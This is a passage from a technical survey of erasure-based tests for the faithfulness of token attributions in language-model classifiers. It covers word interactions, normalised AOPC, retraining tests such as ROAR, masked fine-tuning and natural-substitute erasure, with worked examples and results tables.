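Comprehensiveness fell on every dataset, by as much as 24 points. Sufficiency worsened from −1.5 to 15.4 on the sentence pairs but changed much less on most of the other datasets. Hase and colleagues think unfamiliar inputs make good scores easier to find, because more of the possible erasures push the model's confidence towards 0 or 1.

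The objection Hase and colleagues raise against Hooker and colleagues also applies to this result, because a model with counterfactual training is a different model from the ordinary one. Learning from texts with most of their words missing may have taught it to draw on more of the words, so that losing a few has less effect. The 24 points therefore don't measure how wrong the ordinary model's score was. Hase and colleagues recommend the training because the resulting scores depend more on what the model learned from data, and they warn against preferring ordinary models just because those models' explanations score better.

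Random search had better sufficiency than LIME in nine of ten comparisons, across five datasets and both kinds of training, by as much as 21.5 points. LIME had better comprehensiveness in seven of the ten. The comparison favours random search because it picks its rationales by the same score used to grade them, while LIME ranks tokens using a simple approximation of the model's behaviour around the text being explained. For the same reason, random search is much harder to beat than a random baseline, which does not choose among its random sets.

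A method that uses only a model's erasure scores can thus outperform a widely used explanation method on one of those scores. Hase and colleagues' best method, parallel local search, starts from random sets of tokens and repeatedly swaps tokens, keeping any swap that improves the score. On the yes-or-no questions, it reached a comprehensiveness of 72.8 with the ordinary model, compared with 55.8 for random search. If part of a score comes from the model's response to strange text, a search this effective will favour rationales that leave strange text.

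### Evidence from newer models

Feng and colleagues studied networks older than BERT, and BERT and RoBERTa are themselves small and old by current standards. We can't apply the exact figures from these models to today's models, but related problems have appeared in newer ones. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which large language models answered questions without the necessary information in the input, similar to what input reduction revealed in 2018. *ICE* (2026) reports that judgments of faithfulness for language models still depend on the erasure operator.

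Like Hase and colleagues, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that zero vectors, random tokens and arbitrary masks usually take a language model outside its training data. The result then reflects how the model extrapolates instead of what the missing token contributed. They accept an erasure as valid only if the model's training included inputs with missing tokens, so they trained Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on masked text from the start.

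## Do words contribute to a prediction independently?

An attribution gives each token its own score, but an erasure test usually removes several tokens at once. The scores predict the result of such a test only if the tokens contribute independently. Written as a formula, independence means that for every set S of tokens in the text:

f(x) − f(x without S) = the sum of the scores of the tokens in S

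If "superb" scores 0.3 and "funny" scores 0.2, erasing both must lower the output by exactly 0.5. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) calls this requirement sensitivity-n, where n is the number of features erased. None of the attribution methods it compared can meet the requirement for every n.

A rationale does not need the formula, because it is already a set of words to erase. Picking the top k tokens by their individual scores is riskier, because it assumes that the tokens with the largest separate effects also have the largest joint effect.

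Words do not always contribute to a prediction independently. In an invented example, a classifier's raw score for "positive" rises by 3 if a review contains "superb" or "excellent" (or both), and by 1 if it contains "funny". The review being classified contains all three words.

| Words erased | Fall in the raw score |
|---|---|
| "superb" | 0 |
| "excellent" | 0 |
| "funny" | 1 |
| "funny" and "superb" | 1 |
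| "superb" and "excellent" | 3 |

Scoring each word by erasing it alone would rank "funny" first, but erasing any pair that includes "funny" lowers the score by only 1. Erasing the two words that individually scored zero lowers it more than erasing any other pair.

### Redundancy, conjunction and saturation

The classifier combines "superb" and "excellent" like a logical OR, so erasing either word alone does nothing. The formula therefore requires each word to score 0, but it also requires the two scores to add up to 3, which is a contradiction.

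A classifier that computes a conjunction, or logical AND, might output 1 for a medical note containing both "chest" and "pain", and 0 otherwise. Erasing either word from such a note lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each word should score 1. Erasing both also lowers the output by 1, although the scores add up to 2.

Saturation can break the formula even if the model simply adds up the evidence from each word. With two classes, the probability depends on the logit, which is the raw score of the predicted class minus that of the other class:

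p = 1 / (1 + exp(−logit))

The curve that converts a logit to a probability flattens as the probability approaches 0 or 1. Suppose three tokens each add 2 to the logit and nothing else contributes. As a tester erases them one at a time, the probability falls by very different amounts.

| Tokens left | Logit | Probability | Fall at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0.998 | |
| 2 | 4 | 0.982 | 0.016 |
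| 1 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.101 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.381 |

The tokens contribute equally, but the last one erased looks about 25 times as important as the first. Erasing any one of them alone lowers the probability by only 0.016. These separate drops add up to about 0.05, but erasing all the tokens together lowers the probability by about 0.50. Measuring the drop in the logit avoids this problem, because each erasure lowers the logit by 2, but it does not help with redundancy or conjunction.

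Gradient methods can miss a saturated feature. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. On the flat part the gradient is zero, so the feature gets no credit, even though the output would be 0 without it.

### The best possible score depends on the model

Interactions also limit how high an erasure score can go. Edin and colleagues show this with four small models. Each has four inputs, which are 1 when present and 0 when erased, and outputs 1 when all four are present:

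- **Model 1 (linear):** 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄
- **Model 2 (linear):** 0.0x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄
- **Model 3 (OR):** 0.7(x₁ or x₂) + 0.3(x₃ or x₄)
- **Model 4 (AND):** 0.7(x₁ and x₂) + 0.3(x₃ and x₄)

For the linear models, the weights are a perfect attribution. The other two models have no such obvious attribution, so Edin and colleagues tried every order of erasure and kept the best score. Comprehensiveness here is the average of the total falls in the model's output after one, two, three and four erasures.

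| Model | Order of erasure | Total fall after each erasure | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (linear) | x₄, x₂, x₁, x₃ | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.75 |
| 2 (linear) | x₃, x₄, x₂, x₁ | 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.90 |
| 3 (OR) | x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ | 0.0, 0.7, 0.7, 1.0 | 0.60 |
| 4 (AND) | x₁, x₃, x₂, x₄ | 0.7, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.925 |

The two linear attributions are equally correct, but the one for Model 2 scores higher because that model relies mostly on one input. No explanation of Model 3 can score above 0.60, because erasing only one of two redundant inputs has no effect.

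Model 4 also shows how ranking inputs by their separate effects can go wrong. Erasing each input alone lowers the output by 0.7, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3. A tester who follows that ranking erases x₁ and then x₂, but erasing x₂ has no effect once x₁ is gone. The cumulative falls after each erasure are 0.7, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.0, so comprehensiveness is 0.85 instead of 0.925, even though every individual score was accurate.

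Trained classifiers differ in the same way. On short restaurant and business reviews, Edin and colleagues found that the highest possible AOPC was around 0.3 for one classifier and 0.8 for another. A score of 0.25 is therefore close to the best possible for the first classifier but poor for the second. They list eleven studies that compared AOPC between models without correcting for this, including one by Hase and colleagues. Its comparison of ordinary and counterfactual training may partly reflect a change in the range of possible scores.

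### Normalised AOPC

To make models comparable, Edin and colleagues rescale the score using the lowest and highest AOPC that any order of erasure can produce for that model and text:

normalised AOPC = (score − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

This is the version in the paper's algorithm. The equation in the main text subtracts the upper limit in the numerator, which would give values between −1 and 0.

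The limits are 0.50 and 0.75 for Model 1, and 0.35 and 0.90 for Model 2, so the perfect attribution for each now scores 1. For Model 4, the limits are 0.65 and 0.925, and the ranking by separate effects scores (0.85 − 0.65) / (0.925 − 0.65) = 0.73.

Finding the exact limits means trying every order, and a text of only 12 tokens has about 479 million. Edin and colleagues therefore use beam search, which keeps a fixed number B of promising partial orders:

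1. Start with an empty order.
2. Extend every order in the beam by each token that it does not yet contain.
3. For each extended order, erase its tokens, measure the fall in the output and add this to the order's running total.
4. Keep the B orders with the highest totals when looking for the upper limit, or the lowest totals when looking for the lower limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the orders contain all N tokens, then divide the best total by N.

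This takes about BN² runs of the model. With B = 5, BERT on one A100 graphics processor took around a minute for a text of 100 tokens and around ten minutes for one of 512 tokens.

A narrow beam can miss the true limit when tokens interact. In Model 3, every first erasure has an effect of zero. If a search with B = 1 happens to start with x₃, x₄ appears to be the best next step, and the search ends with an upper limit of 0.40 instead of 0.60. Edin and colleagues choose B by doubling it until the limits stop changing. A beam of 5 was enough for most of their datasets, but a dataset of news articles needed 1,000. They suspect interactions are the reason but have not tested this.

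The table uses Kendall's rank correlation to show how closely the rankings before and after normalisation agree. A value of 1 means the order stays the same.

| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Short film reviews | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Long film reviews | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
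| Sentence pairs | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| News topics | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalisation usually changed the order of the models more than the order of the attribution methods. The exception is sufficiency on the sentence pairs, where the order of the models did not change at all. The study trained or borrowed at most three classifiers specifically for that task and at most three for news topics, so these correlations may depend on very few comparisons.

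Edin and colleagues recommend normalising scores when comparing models, including copies trained with different random seeds, and when judging whether a single score is high. They consider it unnecessary when comparing attribution methods on one model. Normalising doesn't change the order of the methods on a single text, because they all have the same score limits, but it can change their ranking by average score across texts, because it gives more weight to texts with a narrow range of possible scores.

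Normalisation corrects the scale but doesn't help the attributions account for interactions between words. Even after rescaling, the best attribution method reached a comprehensiveness of 0.75 on one BERT classifier but only 0.44 on a RoBERTa classifier trained on the same film reviews. Edin and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa's reasoning may fit the independence assumption less well, but testing this would require studying the model's internals.

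### Why attention makes words interact

The design of a transformer gives a general reason to expect interactions. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, prove that a single-layer transformer cannot represent a model that adds up a score for each token. The only exceptions are trivial models whose output is constant or depends only on the first token. Their proof uses a text that repeats one word:

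1. If "perfect" adds 1.5 to an additive model's logit, then "perfect perfect" must add 3.0 and "perfect perfect perfect" must add 4.5.
2. In the transformer, every copy of "perfect" has the same value vector, which holds the information that attention passes on.
3. Attention weights add up to one, so attention takes an average of these vectors. An average of identical vectors is the same vector, however many copies there are.
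4. The rest of the network therefore receives the same input each time and gives the same output, which contradicts step 1.

The argument extends to several layers, because identical outputs from one layer become identical inputs to the next.

The proof leaves out the position numbers that real transformers use, which would let the network distinguish the copies. A marker token at the start of the text, like BERT's, would also break the exact tie. If attention spread evenly over the marker and the copies, the copies' share would grow from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 as the word was repeated. An additive model needs equal steps, not shrinking ones, so the rest of the network would have to undo the averaging. Leemann and colleagues argue that networks of a reasonable size cannot learn to do this for all possible texts.

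They tested the claim on ordinary transformers with position numbers, including BERT and GPT-2. They generated texts from a vocabulary of ten words, labeled them with an additive rule, and trained the models on these texts. When they repeated the word "perfect", the transformers' outputs stayed almost constant, and adding layers did not help. Simple fully connected networks learned the additive rule fairly well.

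The theorem rules out a single set of word scores that works for every possible text. An attribution only has to describe one text and its erased versions, and the theorem does not establish how large its errors will be there. Leemann and colleagues conclude that additive explanations cannot describe transformers well, but this conclusion goes further than the proof and depends on measurements.

Attention can also produce the redundancy described earlier. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three positions whose attention weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and whose values are 1, 1 and 0. The output is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. Blocking the first position shifts all the weight to the second, so the output is still 1. Blocking the first two positions shifts all the weight to the third, so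 the output falls to 0.

They call this attention self-repair and found it in every language model they tested. They compare it to a firing squad of two soldiers. Stopping either soldier from shooting would not save the prisoner, so testing one soldier at a time would make both look innocent. The closed attention mask, a common erasure operator, rescales the remaining weights in the same way, so it can make a word look unimportant when another word carries similar information.

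### How large are the interactions?

In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) measured how well additive scores describe real language models. They masked thousands of random sets of words or sentences, recorded the outputs and calculated R², the share of the variation in those outputs that an explanation accounts for. Their own method, also called SPEX, scores groups of words or sentences as well as individual ones.

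| Task | Length | R², best additive scores | R², SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Counting and arithmetic questions | 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| Counting and arithmetic questions | 512–1,023 words | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Questions about several articles | 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Questions about several articles | 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | 0.63 |

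Additive scores worked best on short film reviews, where a model can do fairly well by weighing positive and negative words. They did much worse on questions about several articles. These questions often require the model to combine facts from two or three sentences, so the sentences form a conjunction. DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, processed the reviews, and a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 processed the questions.

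For the reviews, Kang and colleagues measured the raw score for "positive", so the flattening of probabilities cannot explain the gap. SPEX also left much of the variation in long texts unexplained, which could be due to more complicated interactions or to too few masked texts to estimate so many scores.

A follow-up study, *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), gives some evidence that a lack of data does not explain the weakness of additive scores. As the number of masked texts increased, additive scores stopped improving while scores with interactions kept getting better. Across the study's datasets, erasing features chosen by taking interactions into account also changed the output over 20% more than erasing the same number chosen from additive scores.

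The location of the interactions also follows a pattern. Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, used a formula for pairs that compares four versions of a text:

interaction = size of [output(full) − output(without A) − output(without B) + output(without both)] / size of output(full)

The result is zero if A and B contribute independently. It is 1 for the OR and AND rules with outputs of 0 and 1. Singhvi and colleagues applied the formula to GPT-2 and BERT as the models predicted words in Wikipedia articles. Interactions were strongest between words that were close to each other and to the word being predicted. In BERT, they were also stronger between words with a close grammatical connection.

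Both models often showed stronger interactions between words in fixed expressions such as "break a leg", whose meaning does not come from the separate words. This held at all distances in BERT, but in GPT-2 mainly when the words were further apart and further from the predicted word. Attributions are therefore likely to be least reliable for idioms and for words that modify each other, such as "not" and "good".

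### Are additive scores good enough nearby?

Supporters of attributions can reply that the scores only need to be accurate for inputs close to the original text. Kang and colleagues chose masks uniformly from all possible sets, so about half of each text was missing on average. Additive scores could be more accurate when only a few words are missing.

Leemann and colleagues tested smaller erasures by removing up to ten random tokens from each text. They compared existing attribution methods with their own, SLALOM, which gives each token a value v and an importance s. The importances determine how much each value counts:

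logit = Σ αᵢvᵢ, where αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

Suppose "superb" has a value of 3 and an importance of 2, while "the" has a value of 1 and an importance of 0. When each word appears alone, the logit is 3 for "superb" and 1 for "the". When they appear together, "superb" gets a weight of 0.88 and "the" gets 0.12. The formula averages their values using these weights, as attention does, so the logit is 0.88 × 3 + 0.12 × 1 = 2.76, not 4, the sum of the separate logits.

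SLALOM predicted the change in output with up to 70% less error than the next best method, so additive scores can be improved on even for small erasures. However, SLALOM did about as well as SHAP on a standard test that used only the ranking of the tokens, so additive scores can apparently rank words usefully even when they misjudge the size of the effects. SLALOM still gives each word the same two scores in every context, so it cannot represent a phrase whose meaning differs from that of its words.

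### Infidelity as a test of additivity

Comprehensiveness uses an attribution only to decide which tokens to erase. A different measure, infidelity, also checks the numbers. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it for any kind of change to the input. For erased tokens it becomes:

infidelity = average over random sets S of (sum of the scores in S − [f(x) − f(x without S)])²

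*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* points out that the predicted change here comes from the attribution itself. Lower infidelity is better, and it is zero if the additive formula holds for every set the tester erases.

Suppose two words are redundant, so the output falls from 1 to 0 only when both are missing. Suppose also that the tester erases the first word alone, the second word alone, and both together equally often.

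| Scores of the two words | Squared error, first erased | Squared error, second erased | Squared error, both erased | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 1/3 and 1/3 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The last row shows the best result possible with two scores. The remaining error comes from the form of the explanation, since two separate numbers cannot describe an OR.

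The result depends on which sets of words the tester erases. If the tester erases only one word at a time, the scores 0 and 0 have an infidelity of zero, and the test misses the redundancy. Yeh and colleagues prove that several familiar attributions are each optimal for a different choice. Scores based on single erasures are optimal for erasing single features, the game-theory scores that SHAP estimates are optimal for a certain mixture of larger sets, and gradients are optimal for tiny changes to one feature at a time.

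Two attribution methods can therefore disagree because they measure different things. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* compares single-pixel erasure with integrated gradients on an image. Once about 20 pixels had been removed, following the integrated gradients ranking changed the output more. The paper interprets this to mean that single-pixel erasure better describes each pixel's effect in isolation, while integrated gradients better describes the pixels' joint effect. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a similar tension between accuracy at the original input and average accuracy over the altered inputs around it.

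### Scores for pairs and spans

An explanation can also include interactions between words. Kang and colleagues use the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", which a classifier labels positive. Additive methods give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", although "fails" would normally count against the film. SPEX instead identifies "never" and "fails" as a pair that forms a double negative.

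*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes explanations that score single tokens, pairs of tokens and spans (whole phrases). In its fact-checking example, the important single tokens could include "Rodney", "California" and "USA". A pair score can show that the model matched "Rodney" in the claim with "Rodney" in the evidence, which single-token scores cannot show. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) applies pair scores to the language model Gemma 3. For a prompt about a recipe, "recipe", "vegan" and "butter" had the highest single-token scores, while the pair scores picked out "honey" with "butter" and "is" with "vegan".

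Scores for larger groups of words can help explain a model's mistakes. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a changed version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track. Asked whether it is true that one should not pull the lever, the model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error mainly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a joint effect of both occurrences together with "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of this moral puzzle.

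Interactions between words are hard to measure because there are so many possible combinations. A text of 100 words contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and methods that check every combination become impractical beyond about 20 words. SPEX avoids checking them all by assuming that only a few interactions matter, but it still needs around 20,000 runs of the model for a text of 100 words. Butler and colleagues cut the number of runs to about a tenth. They found that when a group of words interacts strongly, smaller groups within it usually do too, so a search can build up from small groups to large ones. The resulting list of interactions can also be slow to work through by hand, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge.

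### When is a heatmap enough?

A heatmap can be enough for questions about single words. If a user wants to know how the prediction would change without one particular word, the score from erasing that word gives the exact change, even if the model contains interactions between words. But the user can't add up several of these scores to get the effect of erasing those words together.

A heatmap can also rank tokens correctly when the model adds up evidence and only the final probability saturates. The token with the largest effect on the logit then also has the largest effect on the probability, although saturation distorts the sizes of the effects. Short reviews with a few clear sentiment words may roughly fit this case.

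A tester can check for interactions before relying on the top k tokens. For five tokens, this takes seven runs of the model: one on the full text, one without each token, and one without all five. If removing all five lowers the logit by about as much as the separate removals added together, additive scores are a reasonable summary for that set. If removing all five lowers it by much more than that sum, some of the tokens are probably redundant, and if by much less, the model probably needs several of them together. These two effects can cancel out, so repeating the check on a few smaller subsets is worthwhile.

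If the check fails, the tester can specify a set of words and erase them together, or score pairs and phrases. This matters most for negation, idioms, repeated evidence and questions that combine several facts, because a heatmap can score every word accurately without showing how the model combined them.

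## Can erased inputs be made familiar to the model?

To stop unfamiliar text from distorting erasure scores, researchers have trained models on texts with gaps, filled gaps with natural words, or erased words only partly. Each method needs a further assumption to connect its result to the original prediction.

### Removing words and retraining

Hooker and colleagues turned their retraining experiments on images into a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted it to text classifiers:

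1. Compute an attribution for every text in the training and test data.
2. Replace the top 10% of the tokens in each text with mask tokens.
3. Train a new model on the masked training texts and measure its performance on the masked test texts.
4. Repeat with 20% of the tokens, then 30%, and so on up to 90%.
5. Do the same with randomly chosen tokens and compare the results.

The new models train on masked inputs, so masks are no longer out of distribution. If the attribution identifies the important tokens, models trained without those tokens should perform worse than models trained without randomly chosen ones.

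A poor result is ambiguous because texts often repeat their evidence. In the review "The movie is great. I really liked it.", the original model may rely entirely on "great". If a tester masks "great" everywhere and trains a new model, that model can learn to use "liked" instead and lose no accuracy. A faithful attribution then looks no better than chance.

Madsen and colleagues therefore made the test recursive. After each round, they compute attributions from the newly trained model before choosing more tokens to mask. Once "great" is gone, the new model has to use "liked", so a faithful attribution ranks that word first and the next round masks it. Hooker and colleagues' artificial dataset has four informative numbers that are redundant with each other. On this dataset, the recursive test, unlike ordinary ROAR, gave exactly the same curve as removing those four first.

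They summarise each curve in one number:

score = area between the random curve and the attribution's curve / area between the random curve and the performance with everything masked

A score of 100% means that performance immediately falls to the level it reaches when everything is masked. A score of zero means the attribution does no better than random choice, and a negative score means it does worse.

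The study covered eight datasets, an LSTM and RoBERTa, with four attribution methods for the LSTM and three for RoBERTa. Judging by the 95% confidence intervals, 48 of the 56 scores were above zero, five were indistinguishable from zero and three were below it. Most attributions therefore beat random choice, but the size of their advantage varied greatly:

| Dataset | Method | LSTM (%) | RoBERTa (%) |
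|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | Gradient | 3.1 | 25.4 |
| Long film reviews | Integrated gradients | 32.5 | 35.1 |
| Sentence pairs | Gradient | 18.7 | 50.7 |
| Sentence pairs | Integrated gradients | −13.9 | 56.7 |
| Artificial question answering | Gradient | 73.0 | 34.0 |
| Artificial question answering | Integrated gradients | 25.9 | −27.9 |

Integrated gradients took about 50 times as much computation as the plain gradient and was often no better. Madsen and colleagues conclude that nobody can recommend one method in general and people need to test the methods on their own task and model.

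Retraining also gives the new models a clue to the correct label that the original model never had. The attributions in this study explain the correct label, so the choice of words to mask depends on that label. Suppose the attributions lead the tester to mask "bad" in negative reviews. The reviews that still contain "bad" are then mostly positive, and a new model can learn that "bad" indicates a positive review. On the artificial questions, RoBERTa's performance rose slightly when the share of masked tokens reached 60%. Madsen and colleagues argue that this leak of label information can make an attribution look less faithful than it is but never more, which would make a high score more trustworthy than a low one.

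### Which model does the test describe?

Hase and colleagues object that a retrained model is not the model being explained, and this objection applies to ROAR. In the recursive version, every set of attributions after the first explains a retrained model rather than the original.

Madsen and colleagues accept this objection, saying that their test measures how faithful a method tends to be for a type of model on a given task and cannot evaluate one trained model. To apply the result to the original classifier, a tester has to assume that models trained in a similar way reason similarly. The retrained French news classifiers had differing attributions, which gives some reason to doubt that assumption. An average over thousands of texts and several random seeds may still be a fair guide to a method's usual quality, but it is little help in judging any single explanation.

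The test is also expensive. With nine masking levels and five seeds, each attribution method needs 45 training runs per dataset.

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, reduce the computation needed by training one stand-in model for all the attribution methods. They fine-tune the original model on inputs with random parts removed, up to a fixed share of each input. The attributions do not influence which parts are removed, so the gaps do not reveal the label.

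The test removes a random portion of the rationale, but never a larger share of the text than the maximum erased in training. Suppose that limit is 10% and a 100-token text has a 40-token rationale. Removing half of the rationale would erase 20 tokens, so the test erases only 10, chosen at random from the 40. The score is the resulting drop in the stand-in's accuracy.

The limit is also useful because it lowers the score of a rationale that is longer than the set of tokens that matter, since some of the 10 erased tokens will then be unimportant. Zheng and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the length at which the score stops rising is the number of tokens in the most important group. The proof assumes that the attribution ranks the tokens correctly and that they fall into distinct levels of importance.

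To check the erasure tests themselves, Zheng and colleagues replaced increasing amounts of an attribution with random noise. A good test should rank the noisier versions lower. For one type of heatmap on a set of small photographs, the correlation with the correct order (with signs arranged so that 1 is perfect) was 0.60 for F-Fidelity, −0.81 for ordinary erasure and −0.99 for ROAR, which ranked the versions almost exactly backwards.

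On text, by contrast, ordinary erasure already ranked the versions almost perfectly, both for film reviews and for yes-or-no questions, so F-Fidelity had little room to improve. This suggests that unfamiliar inputs do not always ruin an erasure test. However, detecting large amounts of added noise is much easier than choosing between two reasonable attributions, where a small distortion could change the result.

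F-Fidelity avoids the repeated training and the leak, but it still runs the test on a copy of the model that has had extra training. Using the result to judge explanations of the original assumes that this training did not change which words the model relies on.

### Making masks part of ordinary training

The objection about stand-ins does not apply if people test the same model they use. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2024) proposes training the classifier from the outset so that a tester can mask any of its input tokens.

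Masked fine-tuning leaves half the texts in each small training batch complete. For each of the other texts, it draws a random masking rate between 0% and 100% and masks that share of the tokens at random. The counterfactual training described earlier is similar but uses a few fixed rates.

Masked fine-tuning did not reduce RoBERTa's performance on complete texts across 16 datasets, though it took roughly twice as many passes through the data. Training only on masked texts did reduce performance, and it often failed to find a good solution. Masked fine-tuning also had trouble finding a good solution on two artificial datasets, where the larger RoBERTa failed with up to three of five random seeds.

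Madsen, Reddy and Chandar then checked whether masked texts had become familiar to the model. With every token masked, a model should still do at least as well as always guessing the most common class. Models with masked fine-tuning matched this baseline, while ordinary models did worse. They also used a statistical test to compare the model's activations on masked test texts with those on randomly masked validation texts. For the test texts, they used the masks each attribution method had chosen, since these could differ from random masks. Only models with masked fine-tuning passed consistently, and a pass shows only that the test found no sign of unfamiliar input, not that there was none.

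The faithfulness test then works like recursive ROAR without retraining. The table shows how far performance on short film reviews fell below the random baseline, averaged over all masking levels.

| Attribution method | Average gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Input times gradient | −3.7 |
| Gradient | 12.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.8 |
| Leave-one-out | 51.6 |
| Search for the best masking order | 56.4 |

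Leave-one-out scores each token by masking it alone. The search optimises almost the same quantity that the test measures, so its high score is expected. Every method except the plain gradient distinguishes evidence for a class from evidence against it. This distinction is an advantage because masking only the evidence for a class can push the model towards the other class.

Masked fine-tuning answers the objection for anyone willing to use the resulting model, but not for someone who has to explain a classifier already in service, because fine-tuning it would produce a different classifier. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar also believe that their training makes attributions more faithful, but they could not test this directly, because measuring faithfulness without the training would require the unfamiliar inputs that they consider invalid.

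Even a new model trained on both complete and masked texts can learn to do well on both without using the same reasoning for each, because the mask tokens reveal which kind of text it has received. Hsia and colleagues' wrapper was an extreme case, with separate rules for complete texts and fragments. There is no evidence that masked fine-tuning produces anything so extreme, but the prediction assumption is still necessary.

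The method also needs a mask token, which many generative models lack. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar suggest adding one through further training, or telling an instruction-following model that parts of its input have been redacted. They leave both ideas for future work.

### Filling the gaps with likely words

Other researchers leave the model unchanged and make the altered text more natural. In 2020, Kim and colleagues proposed input marginalisation, which scores each word by erasing it with the averaging operator described earlier, using substitutes from BERT. They reported that it was more faithful than methods that replaced words with zeros or an unknown-word token.

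In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) reproduced that result and showed that it depended on the test. Kim and colleagues had graded the attributions by having BERT replace the top-ranked words. Pham and colleagues added a test that deleted those words instead, and a leave-one-out attribution that deletes one word at a time. The table shows the area under the resulting confidence curves, where lower is better.

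| Dataset | What the test does to top-ranked words | Input marginalisation | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | Replaces them using BERT | 0.492 | 0.507 |
| Short film reviews | Deletes them | 0.473 | 0.424 |
| Sentence pairs | Replaces them using BERT | 0.282 | 0.333 |
| Sentence pairs | Deletes them | 0.391 | 0.251 |

Each test favoured the attribution method that altered text the same way the test did. Pham and colleagues warn that comprehensiveness and sufficiency have this bias too. The bias may also have helped leave-one-out in the masked fine-tuning study, where both the attribution and the test used masks.

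For a fairer comparison, they used ROAR. Removing the top 10% of words cut the retrained classifiers' accuracy on short film reviews from 92.6% to 74.6% for leave-one-out and 76.2% for input marginalisation. Removing random words instead cut it to 89.2%. The difference between leave-one-out and input marginalisation was statistically significant, but the other five comparisons, which used different amounts or let BERT replace the words, showed no significant difference. One significant result out of six is weak evidence that leave-one-out is better, and there was no evidence that input marginalisation, the more elaborate method, is better.

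Pham and colleagues give two reasons. One is that deleting a single word lowered the classifiers' accuracy by only 1.1 to 4.9 percentage points across three datasets, so inputs with a word missing were already fairly familiar to the models.

The other concerns predictable words. One review called a film "a good stepping stone" for its director, and BERT assigned "stepping" a probability of 0.979 in that position. If a classifier's confidence were 0.95 with "stepping" and 0.15 with any other word, the average weighted by BERT's probabilities would be 0.979 × 0.95 + 0.021 × 0.15 ≈ 0.93. That is only about 0.02 below the original confidence, even though changing the word would reverse the prediction. Input marginalisation compares log-odds instead of probabilities, but the original word still dominates the average. Across the three datasets, BERT's top prediction was the original word between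 49% and 65% of the time.

A low score for "stepping" is reasonable as a measure of how much the word adds to what its context already implies, but misleading as a measure of whether the classifier relied on it. Pham and colleagues also randomised the classifier's final layer, which should change an attribution drastically. On film reviews, this changed the sign of a word's score 62% of the time for input marginalisation and 71% for leave-one-out, so the substitutes had made the attribution less sensitive to the classifier.

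Natural substitutes were more useful when many words were missing. LIME removes about half the words from each altered copy, which lowered accuracy by 16 to 26 points. When BERT filled those gaps, LIME's attributions did slightly but consistently better under three versions of ROAR. Erasure tests also often remove up to half a text, so they may benefit more from natural substitutes than leave-one-out does.

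### Editing the text until the prediction changes

An editor can choose words that favour a different prediction, rather than the most likely words. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, developed a test for generative models that uses a second language model as this kind of editor. They trained the editor by masking between 5% and 50% of the tokens in labelled texts and having it restore the original from the masked text and its label.

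The test has four steps:

1. The model under test classifies a text, and an attribution method ranks the tokens.
2. The tester masks the top 10%.
3. The editor fills the gaps, with the model's second-choice class as the requested label.
4. If the prediction does not change, the tester returns to the original ranking and masks 20%, then 30%, up to a maximum of 50%.

The score is the average percentage of tokens masked to change the prediction, with texts whose prediction never changes counting as 50%. A lower score is taken to mean a more faithful attribution, because it led the editor sooner to the tokens that change the prediction.

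Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh first measured how natural the altered texts were for two versions of Gemma, a 2-billion-parameter model. One version had further training on film reviews, and the other was a general instruction-following model. They counted a text as unfamiliar if the model found it less likely than 99% of the original sentences. These are the percentages of unfamiliar texts when a gradient method chose the words:

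| Way of altering the text | Trained on reviews | General model |
|---|---|---|
| Three editors | 0.4–1.1 | 1.4–8.3 |
| Deletion | 0.3 | 19.9 |
| Closed attention mask | 0.1 | 80.9 |
| Mask token | 0.0 | 94.8 |
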